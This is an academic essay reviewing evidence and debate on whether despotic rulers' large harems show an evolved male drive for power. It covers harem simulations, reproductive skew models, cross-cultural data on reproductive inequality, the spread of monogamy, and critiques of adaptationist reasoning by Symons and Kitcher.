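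Researchers have examined the numbers most closely for Moulay Ismael of Morocco. The *Guinness Book of Records* credited him with 888 children. Oberzaucher and Grammer instead used a report of 600 sons by Dominique Busnot, a French diplomat who visited Morocco in 1704, 1708 and 1712. They chose the first visit because Busnot gave both a number of sons and a period in which the emperor could have fathered them, from his accession at 25 to the age of 57.

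Busnot must have relied on people at court for the number of children. He wrote that the emperor had men killed merely for looking at one of his wives or concubines, so no foreign visitor can have inspected the harem. The emperor's subjects feared him, and people at court had good reason to flatter him.

Modern writers disagree about what Busnot reported. Saadat, citing Guinness, says Busnot reported a total of 525 sons and 342 daughters by 1703, the year before his first visit. Oberzaucher and Grammer say he reported that midwives suffocated the concubines' daughters at birth and spared only those of the four wives. Four women could not have had 342 daughters, so either the midwives spared many more girls than Busnot believed or one of the counts is wrong.

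The simulation's total of 1,171 children consists of the 600 sons and about 571 daughters, the number expected from the usual ratio of roughly 105 boys to 100 girls at birth. If Busnot was right about the midwives, nearly all the daughters were killed within hours of birth. The emperor's reproductive success, counted in children who survived infancy, would then have been little more than 600 at most.

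Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether even 888 children was possible. Dorothy Einon argued in the 1990s that it was not. She assumed that a woman can conceive on only about one day in eight, that 8 per cent of women are infertile, that intercourse at the right time leads to conception 58 per cent of the time, and that 15 to 20 per cent of pregnancies fail. Together, these figures imply few births per act of intercourse. Gould replied in 2000 that sperm survive about twice as long as she supposed, which lengthens the fertile period, and that some of her other figures were also too pessimistic. Scheidel sided with the sceptics and put the likely maximum at 200 to 400 live births.

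Oberzaucher and Grammer simulated the harem day by day. They gave the emperor 504 women, each at a random point in her menstrual cycle. The chance that intercourse led to conception depended on the day of the woman's cycle and her fertility. In some runs it also depended on the emperor's age, because they assumed that his sperm became 1.52 per cent less viable each year. Some pregnancies failed and some children died young. A woman who became pregnant left the pool for eighteen months, to allow for pregnancy and nursing. The emperor avoided menstruating women. In some runs he tended to choose women near ovulation, because experiments suggest that people find women's faces slightly more attractive at that time.

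The chance of conception on each day came from one of three models. The Wilcox-Weinberg and Barrett-Marshall models use data from couples in long-term studies. The third, by Wolfgang Jöchle, uses conceptions among the wives of German soldiers who came home briefly during the world wars, and conceptions after rape. Jöchle concluded that rare intercourse or strong emotion might itself cause a woman to ovulate. Oberzaucher and Grammer thought this fitted a concubine who seldom saw the emperor.

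The table shows how many children the simulated emperor had in 32 years if he had intercourse once a day.

| Assumptions | Wilcox-Weinberg | Barrett-Marshall | Jöchle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm does not age; he tends to choose women near ovulation | 802 | 713 | 1,387 |
| Sperm ages; he tends to choose women near ovulation | 617 | 547 | 1,066 |
| Sperm ages; he does not choose by ovulation | 415 | 367 | 898 |
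| As above, but he also falls in love and has favourites, and half the women's cycles coincide | 356 | 311 | 656 |

Only the Jöchle model reaches 1,171, and only if sperm does not age. In the other two models, the emperor needs to have intercourse more than once a day for 32 years. Human ovulation does not normally depend on intercourse, so resting the case on Jöchle's data alone would be unwise.

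The simulation also made the emperor's task harder than necessary. Oberzaucher and Grammer deliberately chose cautious figures and required all 1,171 children to survive the ordinary risks of early childhood. But the daughters whom midwives killed at birth only had to be born to count toward that total. Their mothers, with no baby to nurse, could also have conceived again sooner than the simulation allows.

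The lowest total in the table, 311, comes from the most restrictive version of the simulation and falls within Scheidel's sceptical estimate of 200 to 400. By either estimate, a man in Moulay Ismael's position could have had several hundred children, though long absences or illness would lower the number. The claim that he actually had so many still depends on Busnot's informants.

In the simulation, the number of children stopped rising once the harem reached about 65 women in the Barrett-Marshall model, 70 in the Wilcox-Weinberg model and 110 in the Jöchle model. One man can have intercourse only so often, so once there are always enough women who are not pregnant or nursing, adding more does not give him more children. If the emperor kept 500 concubines, roughly four-fifths of them would have added nothing to his number of children. Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest that he may have kept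 so many for other reasons, such as to keep them from other men.

### Births set against harem size

Surviving records give plausible numbers of both women and children for only a few rulers. The table lists some rulers for whom at least part of this information survives.

| Ruler | Women attributed to him | Children attributed to him |
|---|---|---|
| Rehoboam of Judah | 78 | 88 |
| Ramesses II of Egypt | No reliable total | About 90 |
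| Artaxerxes II of Persia | Hundreds, according to Greek writers | 118 sons |
| Moulay Ismael of Morocco | 504 | 600 sons by 1704 |
| Fath-Ali Shah of Persia | 157 recorded; other reports give 300 to 1,000 | 260 |

None of these men had thousands of children. The ancient kings among them had about a hundred each, as several Aztec emperors supposedly did too. Fath-Ali Shah had fewer than two children per recorded wife, or about one for every four wives if he really had 1,000. A European physician who lived in Iran later in the century used six births as an example of an ordinary family. Women in the shah's harem therefore probably had far fewer children than women whose husbands had only one wife.

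Comparisons of this kind need care because the women in a harem changed over time. Moulay Ismael's concubines had to leave at thirty. If they entered at fifteen, the harem's 500 places would have been filled about twice in 32 years, by perhaps a thousand women in total. The average number of children per woman would then be about half what a count of 500 women suggests.

Fath-Ali Shah's dynasty, the Qajars, offers the best comparison because court historians recorded his wives and children in some detail within a few decades of his death. One historian, the shah's own son, boasted that nobody since Adam had had so many offspring. Saadat reports that 55 sons and 46 daughters were alive when the shah died, and a historian could hardly have invented dozens of living princes when many of his readers knew the family.

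The count of dead children is less reliable. According to one of the historians, 71.4 per cent of them were boys, which would mean that the shah had 168 sons and only 92 daughters in all. Saadat treats the surplus of boys as real and suggests that the harem raised the shah's testosterone, which may favour the conception of sons. A simpler explanation is that nobody kept track of girls who died young. The British diplomat James Morier, who visited during the reign, wrote that the court made no account of females and that he could not find out how many daughters the shah had. With a normal sex ratio, 168 sons would imply about 160 daughters and a total of about 330 births rather than 260.

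The shah's household also shows how the number of wives and concubines can be overestimated. Saadat estimates that the shah's wives and daughters, together with their servants, dancers and singers, may have numbered more than 3,000. A visitor who heard this figure could easily have assumed that all of them were wives or concubines.

A king's sons who survived infancy could still be killed by a brother. Artaxerxes III is said to have killed fifty or eighty of his brothers when their father, Artaxerxes II, died. If the father had 118 sons and the higher number is right, Artaxerxes III killed two-thirds of them. Some would have been grown men with children, so the killings may have reduced their father's line by less than the number suggests. But a count of births does not reflect such losses.

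### What survives these doubts

The exact harem figures are unreliable, and any total in the thousands probably includes servants, attendants or women whom the ruler never met. The practice itself is much better established. Rulers in Peru, China, Mesopotamia and West Africa kept many women and guarded them from other men, and these states had too little contact for all of them to have copied one model. Archives, laws and contracts also support the chronicles' accounts of the practice. A few rulers probably had more than a hundred children, and one or two may have had several hundred.

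This supports Betzig's claim that despots had unusual reproductive success. But in a large state, one king has very little effect on how unequally men reproduce. Suppose a kingdom has a million men who average four children each. A king with 300 children adds 296² ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.09, to the variance in men's reproductive success. If 10,000 nobles have twelve children each, they add 8² × 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.64, about seven times as much. Selection on men's desire for power would therefore have depended far more on nobles, officials and village chiefs than on emperors.

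Chroniclers seldom counted the children of such men. In nineteenth-century Dahomey, in West Africa, village chiefs had more wives and children than commoners, but for most ancient states there is evidence only that high-ranking men could have had more women. In Iran between the third and seventh centuries, noblemen seem to have worried about having too few heirs. Payne describes how Zoroastrian jurists devised temporary marriages and substitute heirs so that aristocratic families could survive despite the high death rate. Scheidel (2021) concluded from later genetic research that conquest sometimes gave victorious men a large reproductive advantage, but not always.

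## The view that despotism is recent and depends on institutions

The kings with hundreds of women ruled states, and the first states arose only about 5,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and lived by foraging for nearly all of that time. Some researchers therefore see large harems as a product of farming, taxes and armies. If they are right, few of our male ancestors had a chance to become despots, and selection had little opportunity to favor those who wanted to.

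Similarly, the sociologist Nicholas Christakis estimates that our ancestors were mainly monogamous from about 300,000 to 10,000 years ago, mainly polygynous for the next 8,000 years, and mainly monogamous since then. Henderson quotes this estimate in *Reverse Dominance Hierarchies* and calculates from it that humans have been monogamous for 97 per cent of their history.

These dates are more exact than the evidence allows. Nobody can observe marriages from 100,000 years ago, so researchers rely heavily on foragers that anthropologists have studied, and most of those societies allow polygyny. Ross and colleagues cite figures showing that, on average among foragers, 14 per cent of married men have more than one wife and 21 per cent of married women have a co-wife. They add that the difference in body size between men and women, along with some evidence from Y chromosomes, suggests mild to moderate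 polygyny in the human past. But *The puzzle of monogamous marriage* (Henrich, Boyd and Richerson, 2012) reports that even very successful foragers rarely have three or four wives. Polygyny is therefore probably old, and only large harems are recent.

### How foragers stop a would-be ruler

Poverty might explain why foragers have small households, since a man who moves camp every few weeks can't store enough food to support ten wives. But poverty alone does not explain how they share food. Summers points out that foragers usually share it fairly evenly even when they have a temporary surplus, and that they have specific rules for dividing meat.

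In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that foragers keep themselves equal on purpose. He describes egalitarian societies as ones in which followers dominate their leaders. Even the strongest man in a camp is weaker than the other men combined, so if the others agree that nobody may give orders, they can enforce the rule against anyone who breaks it.

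Boehm surveyed accounts of societies in Australia, North America, Africa and Asia, and found such enforcement everywhere. The mildest methods were criticism and ridicule. People also disobeyed a man who gave orders, or moved away and left him without followers. If these methods failed, they might depose, expel or kill him.

Weapons make the last threat credible. Boehm thinks this kind of equality began at least 100,000 years ago, and that hunting weapons helped by letting weaker people kill a stronger one at less risk to themselves. Paul Bingham stressed thrown weapons. A dozen people can throw spears at a man from a distance, while only a few at a time can get close enough to punch him. Each attacker then runs less risk of injury, and the fight ends sooner.

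Boehm assumes that people have an urge both to dominate and to resist domination. Other African apes and most settled farming societies have strong hierarchies, which makes egalitarian foragers the exception. Notes on Boehm's work from SIUE, a university in Illinois, sum up his explanation with the maxim "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." Most people cannot expect to end up on top, so they join forces to make sure that nobody does. Boehm therefore agrees with Betzig that people would like power over others, but he rejects the inference that powerful men have usually got their way.

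The sanctions are reasonable evidence that some foragers try to dominate others, since people would not need to punish behavior that never occurred. They do not show that the inclination is inherited or that most men have it. A few ambitious men in each generation would be enough to keep everyone else watchful.

Boehm's account also challenges the claim that selection rewarded domination. If neighbours killed a domineering man at thirty, he lost any children he might have had later. If foragers punished such men for 100,000 years, selection may have weakened the urge to dominate, or favoured men who could judge when it was safe to act on it. An urge inherited from ape ancestors could have survived this punishment, but it would have brought foragers much smaller advantages than it brought kings.

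### What a dominant must concede

Boehm explains how subordinates can restrain a dominant man. Models of reproductive skew calculate how much reproduction he must concede to them. The biologist Sandra Vehrencamp developed the first of these models in 1979 and 1983 for animal groups. In her model, a single dominant animal decides how to divide reproduction, and a subordinate's only defence is to leave and breed alone. In later models, the subordinate can also fight the dominant.

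Summers applied this work to people. He distinguished between the "staying incentive", the reproduction a dominant concedes to a subordinate so that the subordinate will not leave, and the "peace incentive", the reproduction a dominant concedes so that the subordinate will not fight him for his position.

Suppose two unrelated animals can raise ten young together on a good site, while either could raise four there alone. If the subordinate leaves, it can expect to raise three young elsewhere. If it fights, it has an even chance of winning the site and raising four young or dying and raising none, so it raises two on average. The dominant must therefore concede at least three of the ten young to give the subordinate an incentive both to stay and not to fight.

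| Situation | Value of leaving | Value of fighting | Dominant concedes | Dominant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good sites elsewhere, even fight | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Few sites elsewhere, even fight | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Few sites elsewhere, subordinate has a 1 in 10 chance of winning | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 9 |

In the second row, the subordinate loses only one offspring when good sites elsewhere disappear, because it can still threaten to fight. The dominant gains most when the subordinate can neither leave nor fight. Ifaluk's distance from other islands would therefore have helped its chiefs less if commoners could easily have overpowered them.

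Kinship also reduces what the dominant must concede. A full brother shares half of the dominant's genes by descent, so in these models each of the dominant's young counts for the brother as half of one of his own. If the brother stays and has no young, the dominant's ten count as five. If he leaves, he has three of his own and the dominant's four count as two, which also makes five, so he does no worse by staying. An unrelated subordinate may also accept having no young for a while if it stands to inherit the dominant's position.

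These results depend on the dominant's control over who breeds. Suppose instead that the subordinate can take as many of the ten offspring as it likes, and the dominant can respond only by driving it out. The dominant raises four alone, so it tolerates the subordinate until the subordinate takes more than six. If the pair could raise twelve, the subordinate could take eight. Here the subordinate gains from a more productive group, whereas in Vehrencamp's model the dominant does. Summers acknowledges that the two kinds of model make opposite predictions, but he thinks the assumption of full control became more realistic as elites grew stronger. That is plausible, but it means the models cannot by themselves explain how elites became strong.

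### How farming and weapons changed the terms

Farming affected nearly every quantity in these models. A field stays in place, so its owner can defend it and leave it to his sons. A chief can take stored grain and feed it to guards, whereas meat soon rots. Robert Allen argued that extreme despotism was possible in Egypt because crops kept well and the desert around the Nile valley stopped farmers from leaving.

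Some foragers who settled where food was abundant also developed hierarchies, so hierarchy did not strictly require farming. But Summers reports that steep hierarchies with inherited rank were largely confined to settled farmers. He emphasizes inheritance because land that a man can pass to his sons and grandsons is worth more effort to win than the meat from a good week's hunting.

Summers also proposes that despotism rises and falls with the cost of weapons. A small elite can defeat everyone else when good weapons and armour are expensive and take years of training to use, but commoners can fight back when they are cheap and easy to use.

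Several cases fit his proposal. In Bronze Age Denmark, chiefs controlled the trade in metal and the craftsmen who made swords, and the hierarchy may have collapsed once bronze became common. Iron ore was easier to find than the materials for bronze, and cheap iron weapons seem to have made ancient Greece more equal. Armoured knights dominated medieval Europe until longbows and then guns made them vulnerable.

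The proposal is hard to refute with individual cases, because Summers has an explanation for each apparent exception. Early Iron Age China remained very unequal, which he explains by the government's monopoly on iron production. The Aztecs had a steep hierarchy without metal weapons, but he notes that they had obsidian-edged swords, and armour that only nobles could wear. Both explanations may be correct, but a fair test would measure the cost of weapons in many societies before looking at how unequal they were. Keith Otterbein's comparison of 50 societies came closer to such a test, and found that centralised societies more often had professional soldiers and body armour. But a strong government can also create a professional army, so the correlation does not show which came first.

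Summers thinks that people already had both selfish and cooperative tendencies when farming began, and that new conditions then allowed some people to act despotically. In his view, selection did not have to produce a new desire for power. This affects Betzig's argument about royal harems, because the emperors' children would be a late result of motives that had evolved among foragers, and could not have been the reason those motives evolved.

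### Reproductive inequality in 90 societies

Ross and colleagues made the broadest measurement of how unequally people reproduce. They assembled records of 80,223 men and women from 90 living and historical societies and compared them with records for 49 wild mammal species.

Comparing reproductive inequality in people and animals requires a measure that works for both. A common one is the "opportunity for selection", which is the variance in number of offspring divided by the square of the mean. In a village of ten men, one of whom has four wives, if the men average four children each with a variance of 19.2, the measure equals 19.2 ÷ 16 = 1.2. But it counts differences due to luck as inequality, and it is misleading if a sample mixes young men with old ones, since a man of 25 has had less time to have children.

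Ross and colleagues therefore used the multinomial index, M, which allows for both problems. An M of zero means reproduction is as unequal as chance would make it if everyone had children at the same rate. M is positive when reproduction is more unequal than that and negative when it is more equal. Because a few species have very high values, they compared square roots of M, keeping the minus sign where M was negative.

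On average, reproduction was more equal among men than among males of other mammals or other primates. Among women, it was about as unequal as among other female mammals. The difference between people and other mammals remained when Ross and colleagues compared only the 14 human populations where polygyny is common with the 41 polygynous species. The table gives the human value minus the value for other mammals, and the range that has an 89 per cent probability of containing the true difference, according to their model.

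| Measure | Humans minus other mammals | 89 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality among males | −0.59 | −0.87 to −0.32 |
| Inequality among females | 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.43 |
| Male inequality minus female inequality | −0.80 | −1.03 to −0.53 |

These numbers are differences between square roots, so −0.59 does not mean that men are 59 per cent more equal. The result for males is clear, since the whole range lies well below zero, but the result for females is less certain.

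To explain it, Ross and colleagues used a model in which women choose between being a poor man's only wife and a richer man's second wife. A husband has to divide his land and food among his wives. If children need a lot of what he provides, a second wife brings him few extra children, because each wife can raise fewer. In a simplified version of the model, the number of children each wife raises is proportional to r^μ, where r is her share of her husband's resources and μ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much those resources matter. A man who has two wives instead of one then has 2^(1−μ) times as many children. That is 1.74 times as many if μ is 0.2, but only 1.07 times if μ is 0.9.

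Most human fathers provide much more for their children than most male mammals do, which would keep the gain from extra wives small. A king who feeds his concubines from taxes hardly faces this limit, since one more child takes very little from the others. The model therefore fits both modest inequality in most societies and the enormous families of a few rulers.

Reproductive inequality among men was roughly the same whether people lived by foraging, gardening, herding, farming or wages, which is evidence against the idea that farming made it much greater. Ross and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that social norms limit polygyny where wealth would otherwise encourage it, though they add that wealth and rank can vary a great deal among societies that get their food in the same way.

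This finding is weaker evidence about despotic states than it may appear, because Ross and colleagues classified populations by livelihood and marriage rules, not by form of government.

| Way of living | Monogamy imposed | Polygyny allowed but rare | Polygyny common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 10 | 13 | 2 |
| Gardening (horticulture) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Herding, with or without crops | 6 | 2 | 8 |
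| Farming | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Market economy | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Most rulers with large harems lived off farmers in countries that allowed polygyny, but the sample includes only five polygynous farming populations. The populations in the sample average about 890 people, or perhaps 450 men. If one man in a hundred is a noble, a random sample of 450 men from a whole kingdom would include four or five nobles, but a census of one village might include none. The records are suited to studying ordinary communities and can show that most people have not lived under extreme reproductive inequality, but they cannot show how unequal reproduction was in the Inca or Han empires.

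Contrary to the researchers' expectations, men's reproduction was not significantly more equal in the 43 populations that impose monogamy than in those that allow polygyny. The gap between male and female inequality was 0.13 smaller under imposed monogamy than where polygyny was common, but this was partly because reproduction was more unequal among women. If a woman cannot marry a rich man who already has a wife, she may have to marry a poor man and raise fewer children as a result.

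Crude categories may be part of the explanation. In 19 populations with better data, inequality among men did rise with the share of women who had co-wives. But men can also be unequal under monogamy, because a rich man's only wife may raise eight children while a poor man's wife raises two. Von Rueden and Jaeggi's comparison of men's status and fertility also suggests that inequality among men in small societies is modest. Marriage law therefore seems to matter less for inequality among men than the contrast between harems and monogamy suggests.

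### Why monogamy spread

Many countries have banned polygyny, even though the rich and powerful men who gain most from it also have the most influence over the law. Japan banned it in 1880, China and India in the 1950s and Nepal in 1963. Henrich and colleagues attribute these bans to competition between societies. They argue that monogamy makes a complex society safer and richer, so it outcompetes its rivals or they copy its customs.

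They distinguish this socially imposed monogamy from the kind found in some small, poor societies, where no man is rich enough to attract a second wife. The imposed kind goes back to ancient Greece and Rome. Christianity later gave it religious backing, which may have helped it survive opposition from powerful men.

Henrich and colleagues begin with the men whom polygyny leaves single. They imagine a society with 20 men and 20 women. The 12 men of highest status each marry once. Five of these men then take a second wife, two of the five take a third, and the man at the top takes a fourth. All 20 women now have husbands, but eight men, or 40 per cent, have no wife. Henrich and colleagues expect such men to take more risks and commit more crimes, because they have little to lose. They also expect married men to spend money on finding more wives instead of on their children.

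They cite a good deal of evidence linking marriage to crime rates. One study followed boys from a Massachusetts reform school until they were 70 and found them 35 per cent less likely to commit crimes while they were married. In China, provinces introduced the one-child policy at different times, which affected their ratios of males to females. An increase of 0.01 in this ratio went with a 3 per cent rise in violent and property crime. This supports a link between single men and crime, but these men were single because parents preferred sons, not because of polygyny.

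*High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men* (Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato, 2025) disputes the first step, the claim that polygyny leaves many men single. The example of 20 men and 20 women assumes equal numbers of possible husbands and wives. But men often marry younger women, and a growing population has more young people than old. If the population grows by 2 per cent a year and husbands are ten years older than their wives, the women come from a generation about 22 per cent larger than the men's. Men also tend to die younger than women. With 40 possible husbands and 50 possible wives, ten men can have two wives each and the other 30 can still marry.

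Gaddy and colleagues then examined 84.1 million individual records from 74 censuses in 30 countries. They compared districts within each country to see whether those with more polygyny had more men in their twenties who had never married. In six censuses, the districts with more polygyny clearly had more of these men. In 34 they had fewer, and in the other 34 there was no clear relationship.

Deng (2026), in *Polygyny's marriage squeeze is real but temporary*, replied that they had measured only how many husbands were polygynous, not how many wives each had. He pointed out that co-wives often live in separate houses, so a census may miss the connection between them. He instead used the number of wives per husband in each district, and found that young men married later where it was higher. The effect was strongest at ages 20 to 24 and had almost disappeared by the forties. But his measure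 rises automatically when young men stay single, because single men aren't counted as husbands, so part of the correlation may come from how the measure is defined.

The claim that ordinary polygyny leaves 40 per cent of men unmarried for life now looks wrong as a general rule. Polygyny may still delay men's marriages by some years, which could affect crime because young men commit crimes more often than older men. Modern censuses also cannot establish what happened in a kingdom where each noble kept dozens of women.

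Henrich and colleagues cite some direct evidence that monogamy reduces competition among men, from a study of nineteenth-century Mormons. The study divided the opportunity for selection among men by that among women, and the ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.17 as the American government suppressed polygyny. Henrich and colleagues admit that much else changed in those years. The ratio can also fall because reproductive success becomes less equal among women, which is partly what Ross and colleagues found under imposed monogamy.

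In a comparison of 45 rich and 45 poor Mormon husbands, the rich had an average of 3.2 wives and the poor 1.4. But 6.9 children per wife reached age 15 in the poor families, compared with 5.5 in the rich ones. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the rich men neglected their children to look for more wives. The rich men still had more children in total, as Betzig would predict.

The historical argument is the weakest part of Henrich and colleagues' theory. Evidence about crime and children can show that monogamy has benefits, but not that monogamous states prospered because of them. China was one of the largest states in the world for two thousand years without banning polygyny. Henrich and colleagues limit their claim to complex societies with commerce, skilled trades and standing armies, and they accept that polygyny may help groups that live by raiding, since it gives young men a reason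 to fight.

Richard Alexander had earlier suggested that rulers accepted monogamy because they needed soldiers. A ruler who faces frequent wars has to arm many of his subjects, and they will fight harder if they have wives and children of their own to defend. States without monogamy would therefore tend to lose to states with it. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski similarly expected inequality in general to fall as a larger share of the population served in the army. But war can also strengthen a ruler, because people accept more discipline when they fear an enemy.

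Betzig doubts that early monogamy was a concession. In her view, rulers elsewhere had one legal wife and many concubines, much as she believes rich Romans did with their slaves, and the single wife gave them one undisputed heir. If a king divides his land among fifty sons, each may be too weak to defend his share against rivals, whereas a son who inherits all of it can support a harem of his own.

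Betzig seeks to explain why powerful men later gave up their concubines. Besides the chance to emigrate, she points to specialised work. An engineer or a gunsmith takes years to train, so a king can't replace him as easily as a ploughman. Rival kings would also want him, so he can demand more in return for staying, as a subordinate with good prospects elsewhere can in Vehrencamp's model. As more of a country's wealth came to depend on such specialists, rulers had to leave more to their subjects, including the chance to marry.

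Her account fits Rome better than one that treats a law about wives as a limit on all reproduction. It is less clearly right about later Europe. Henrich and colleagues report that by the nineteenth century very few European children were born outside marriage, even though many adults married late or never. The marriage norm evidently restricted births by then, but it may have done so either because the norm had grown stronger or because powerful men had lost their hold over dependent women. To distinguish these explanations, historians would need to know whether rich men's illegitimate children became rare before or after servants and tenants gained the freedom to leave.

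## The view that having many children does not prove an adaptation

Even if powerful men had more children than other men in every recorded society, that would not prove what those men wanted. The harems Betzig describes are examples of adaptive behaviour, but whether they result from an adaptation depends on what selection favoured in the past. Donald Symons, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, argue that researchers cannot determine this by counting children.

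Turke and Betzig did not distinguish between current reproductive success and adaptation. In their paper on Ifaluk, they predicted that human behaviour would be "adaptive, that is, designed to promote maximum reproductive success". To call behaviour "designed" is to make a claim about its evolutionary history, but their evidence was the number of children that living men had fathered.

### What a claim about adaptation involves

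Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen, who defined fitness as the average number of offspring that animals of a given design produce, not the number that one animal happens to have. On this definition, we can learn little about selection from Fath-Ali Shah's 260 children without knowing which feature of his mind led to them and how many children other men with that feature had.

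Symons illustrates the point with his own hypothesis that men evolved to be most attracted to physical signs that a woman has recently become fertile and has not yet had a child. If he is right, ancestral men must have differed in this preference, partly for genetic reasons. Men who had it must also have left more children because of it, so that genes for a psychological mechanism behind the preference spread through the species. *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory* sets out much the same conditions for the claim that people evolved to be xenophobic. The conditions also apply to an urge for power, but royal genealogies cannot show whether some ancestral men inherited a stronger urge than others, and they reveal very little about whether the urge itself brought men more children.

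Comparing men today may not help either, because selection tends to use up the genetic differences it acts on. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, point out that once everyone carries a gene, it no longer causes differences between people, so comparing people cannot detect it. If selection made a desire for power universal long ago, the most ambitious men alive may differ from the rest only in upbringing or luck. Comparing how many children they and other men have would then neither confirm nor refute that the desire evolved.

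Symons would look instead for evidence of design, signs that a mechanism solves a recurrent problem precisely, efficiently and reliably. To test his hypothesis about attraction, he would accept questionnaires, comparisons between cultures, observations in brothels, the effects of brain injuries and analyses of what cosmetics are meant to achieve. He sees no point in checking whether men with the hypothesized preference have more children than men without it.

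### How a count of children can mislead

Counting children is often unnecessary for identifying an adaptation. Examining the lens of an eye is enough to see that it is adapted to focus light, and nobody would conclude otherwise after learning that short-sighted people have larger families. In other cases the count is misleading. Fever may have evolved to fight infection, but people with the highest fevers may have the fewest children because they are the sickest.

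Symons adds that a correlation too small to detect can have a large effect over evolutionary time. Suppose one person in a hundred has a trait that gives them 1 per cent more surviving children, and every child inherits the parent's version. After 500 generations, or about 12,500 years, nearly 60 per cent of people would have the trait. No survey of a few hundred villagers could detect a 1 per cent difference. This is a problem for critics of the evolutionary argument as well as its supporters, because a study that finds no advantage for powerful men may have been too small to detect one.

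He also notes that such correlations leave out men who died before having children, which is a serious problem for research on power. If ten princes fight for a throne, and the winner has 100 children while the nine losers die childless, the princes average ten children. Cautious noblemen who stay at home might average twelve. Ambition would then lower reproductive success, but a historian who studies kings would find only the man with 100 children.

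Symons discussed a case similar to Betzig's. Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that among the Yanomamö of Amazonia, men who had killed had more children than other men of the same age. Paul Turke took this as support for the idea that Yanomamö men strive for a reputation for fierceness because of a facultative adaptation, one that people express only in certain conditions. But Chagnon had measured killing, not reputation, and had proposed no psychological mechanism to test. He assumed only that people imitate successful strategies and pursue what their culture values. If the killers had turned out to have fewer children, he would hardly have concluded that people cannot learn from success.

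Yanomamö men are also unlikely to have a complex adaptation that other men lack. Many genes must work together to build a complex mechanism, and sexual reproduction reshuffles them in every generation. If people differed greatly in those genes, few children would inherit a working set. So men everywhere probably share any mechanism behind the killers' reproductive success. Likewise, if despots have an evolved urge for power, their subjects very likely have it too.

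Symons still finds an indirect use for Chagnon's data. Together with archaeology and other accounts of violence, they suggest that groups of our ancestors often fought each other, and that violent men were not mainly losers or misfits. Betzig's records are harder to use this way because they come from recent states.

Another of his examples is Tibetan polyandry, in which several men share a wife. Crook and Crook compared polyandrous and non-polyandrous Tibetan families and concluded that polyandry raised reproductive success in some circumstances. Those circumstances involved landlords, taxes, monasteries and aristocratic estates, none of which has existed long enough for selection to adapt people to them. The same is true of the taxes, guards and palaces on which a large harem depends.

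### A harem without a desire for power or children

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides described individual organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". People act on inherited desires, such as a liking for sugar, rather than aiming at reproduction.

An instruction to have as many children as possible would not help a mind much. Symons compares a mind with only that instruction to a chess program whose only rule is "win". The program needs rules for moving and evaluating pieces, just as people need desires for particular things, such as food, sex and the good opinion of others.

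A king who wants sex with many different women and likes people to defer to him can punish rivals, ignore women's refusals and feed a large household out of taxes. Without effective contraception, he will have many children even if he never wanted any. He may value power only for what he can get with it, as he values money.

In a passage that Quillette (2025) quotes, Symons observed that in all societies it is mainly men who court, give gifts in exchange for sex and pay prostitutes. Most of these men have no political power, so men's desire for sex cannot by itself be evidence that they desire power.

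The limited evidence about harems fits a desire for sex and deference better than a desire for children. Moulay Ismael reputedly let midwives kill his concubines' daughters, and he kept several times as many women as he needed to maximize his number of children. Fath-Ali Shah's court did not keep count of his daughters. This evidence does not undermine Betzig's argument, which does not depend on despots wanting descendants. The two sides therefore largely agree about why a king fills a harem, but disagree about whether the harem is also evidence of a motive for power.

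To find out, a historian would need to see what a ruler does when he cannot have everything at once.

| What the ruler mainly wants | Behaviour that would support this |
|---|---|
| Sex with many women | He gives up his throne fairly readily if he can keep the women |
| Deference | He is content with a ceremonial office and keeps women he never visits, for display |
| Children | He chooses women who have already borne healthy children, and takes care of daughters as well as sons |
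| Power itself | He clings to command even when it costs him women, wealth and respect |

Successful despots seldom had to choose between sex, deference, children and command, because ruling gave them all four. Deposed or threatened rulers, and officials who could give up authority for comfort, might be more informative than the kings with the largest harems.

This objection is compatible with the idea that people evolved to seek rank. In a passage from 1979 that he reprinted in 1990, Symons counted status-seeking among the "basic adaptations" behind human social life, along with the desire to hold on to sexual partners and other useful people. He called the passage a literary description and not a testable hypothesis, but he plainly found the idea believable. He objects that the number of a king's children adds almost nothing to the evidence that status-seeking is an adaptation.

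### Kitcher and the role of ordinary motives

The philosopher Philip Kitcher reached a similar conclusion from outside the field in his 1985 book *Vaulting Ambition*. *Precis of Vaulting Ambition* (Kitcher 1987) describes a "ladder" of inferences that the biologist E. O. Wilson used to get from nature to human nature. Wilson first shows that some behaviour would maximise the fitness of everyone in a group. If nearly everyone behaves that way, he infers that selection made the behaviour common, and therefore that people differ genetically from ancestors who lacked it. Finally, he concludes that changing society will not easily change the behaviour.

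Each step in the argument can fail. Kitcher notes that behaviour that maximises fitness can spread through imitation, without any change in people's genes. A prince who keeps concubines because his father did would have as many children as one who inherited a special urge to keep them. The last step fails even more often, because people who have behaved alike in every society so far might behave differently in a new one.

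Kitcher also examined the work of Richard Alexander and the anthropologists he inspired, which he thought could be read in two ways. They might mean that people have a hidden mechanism for calculating what will maximise their fitness, but Kitcher found no evidence of one. Or they might mean that familiar human desires evolved, in which case they should explain those desires and not the customs that follow from them. For example, parents probably evolved to want their children to do well. That desire can help explain why some societies leave everything to the eldest child, but it did not evolve because of inheritance rules.

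Kitcher reached the same verdict on Mildred Dickemann's account of why high-ranking families killed newborn girls. When he worked out her proposal in more detail, he found that the conditions in which infanticide would raise a family's reproductive success were very unlikely to occur, and that everyday assumptions about human motives explained the practice better. He still thought Dickemann had uncovered fascinating anthropology. Betzig's history of harems could also be valuable, even if the Darwinian explanation of it is mistaken.

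One of Kitcher's own examples gives some support to Betzig's reasoning about despots. Gibbons live in pairs, probably because the females spread out to find food, so a male cannot guard more than one. A biologist who wants to know what gibbons are disposed to do should ask how they would mate if the search for food did not keep the females apart. Betzig treats despots as men freed from a similar constraint, since nobody can stop them.

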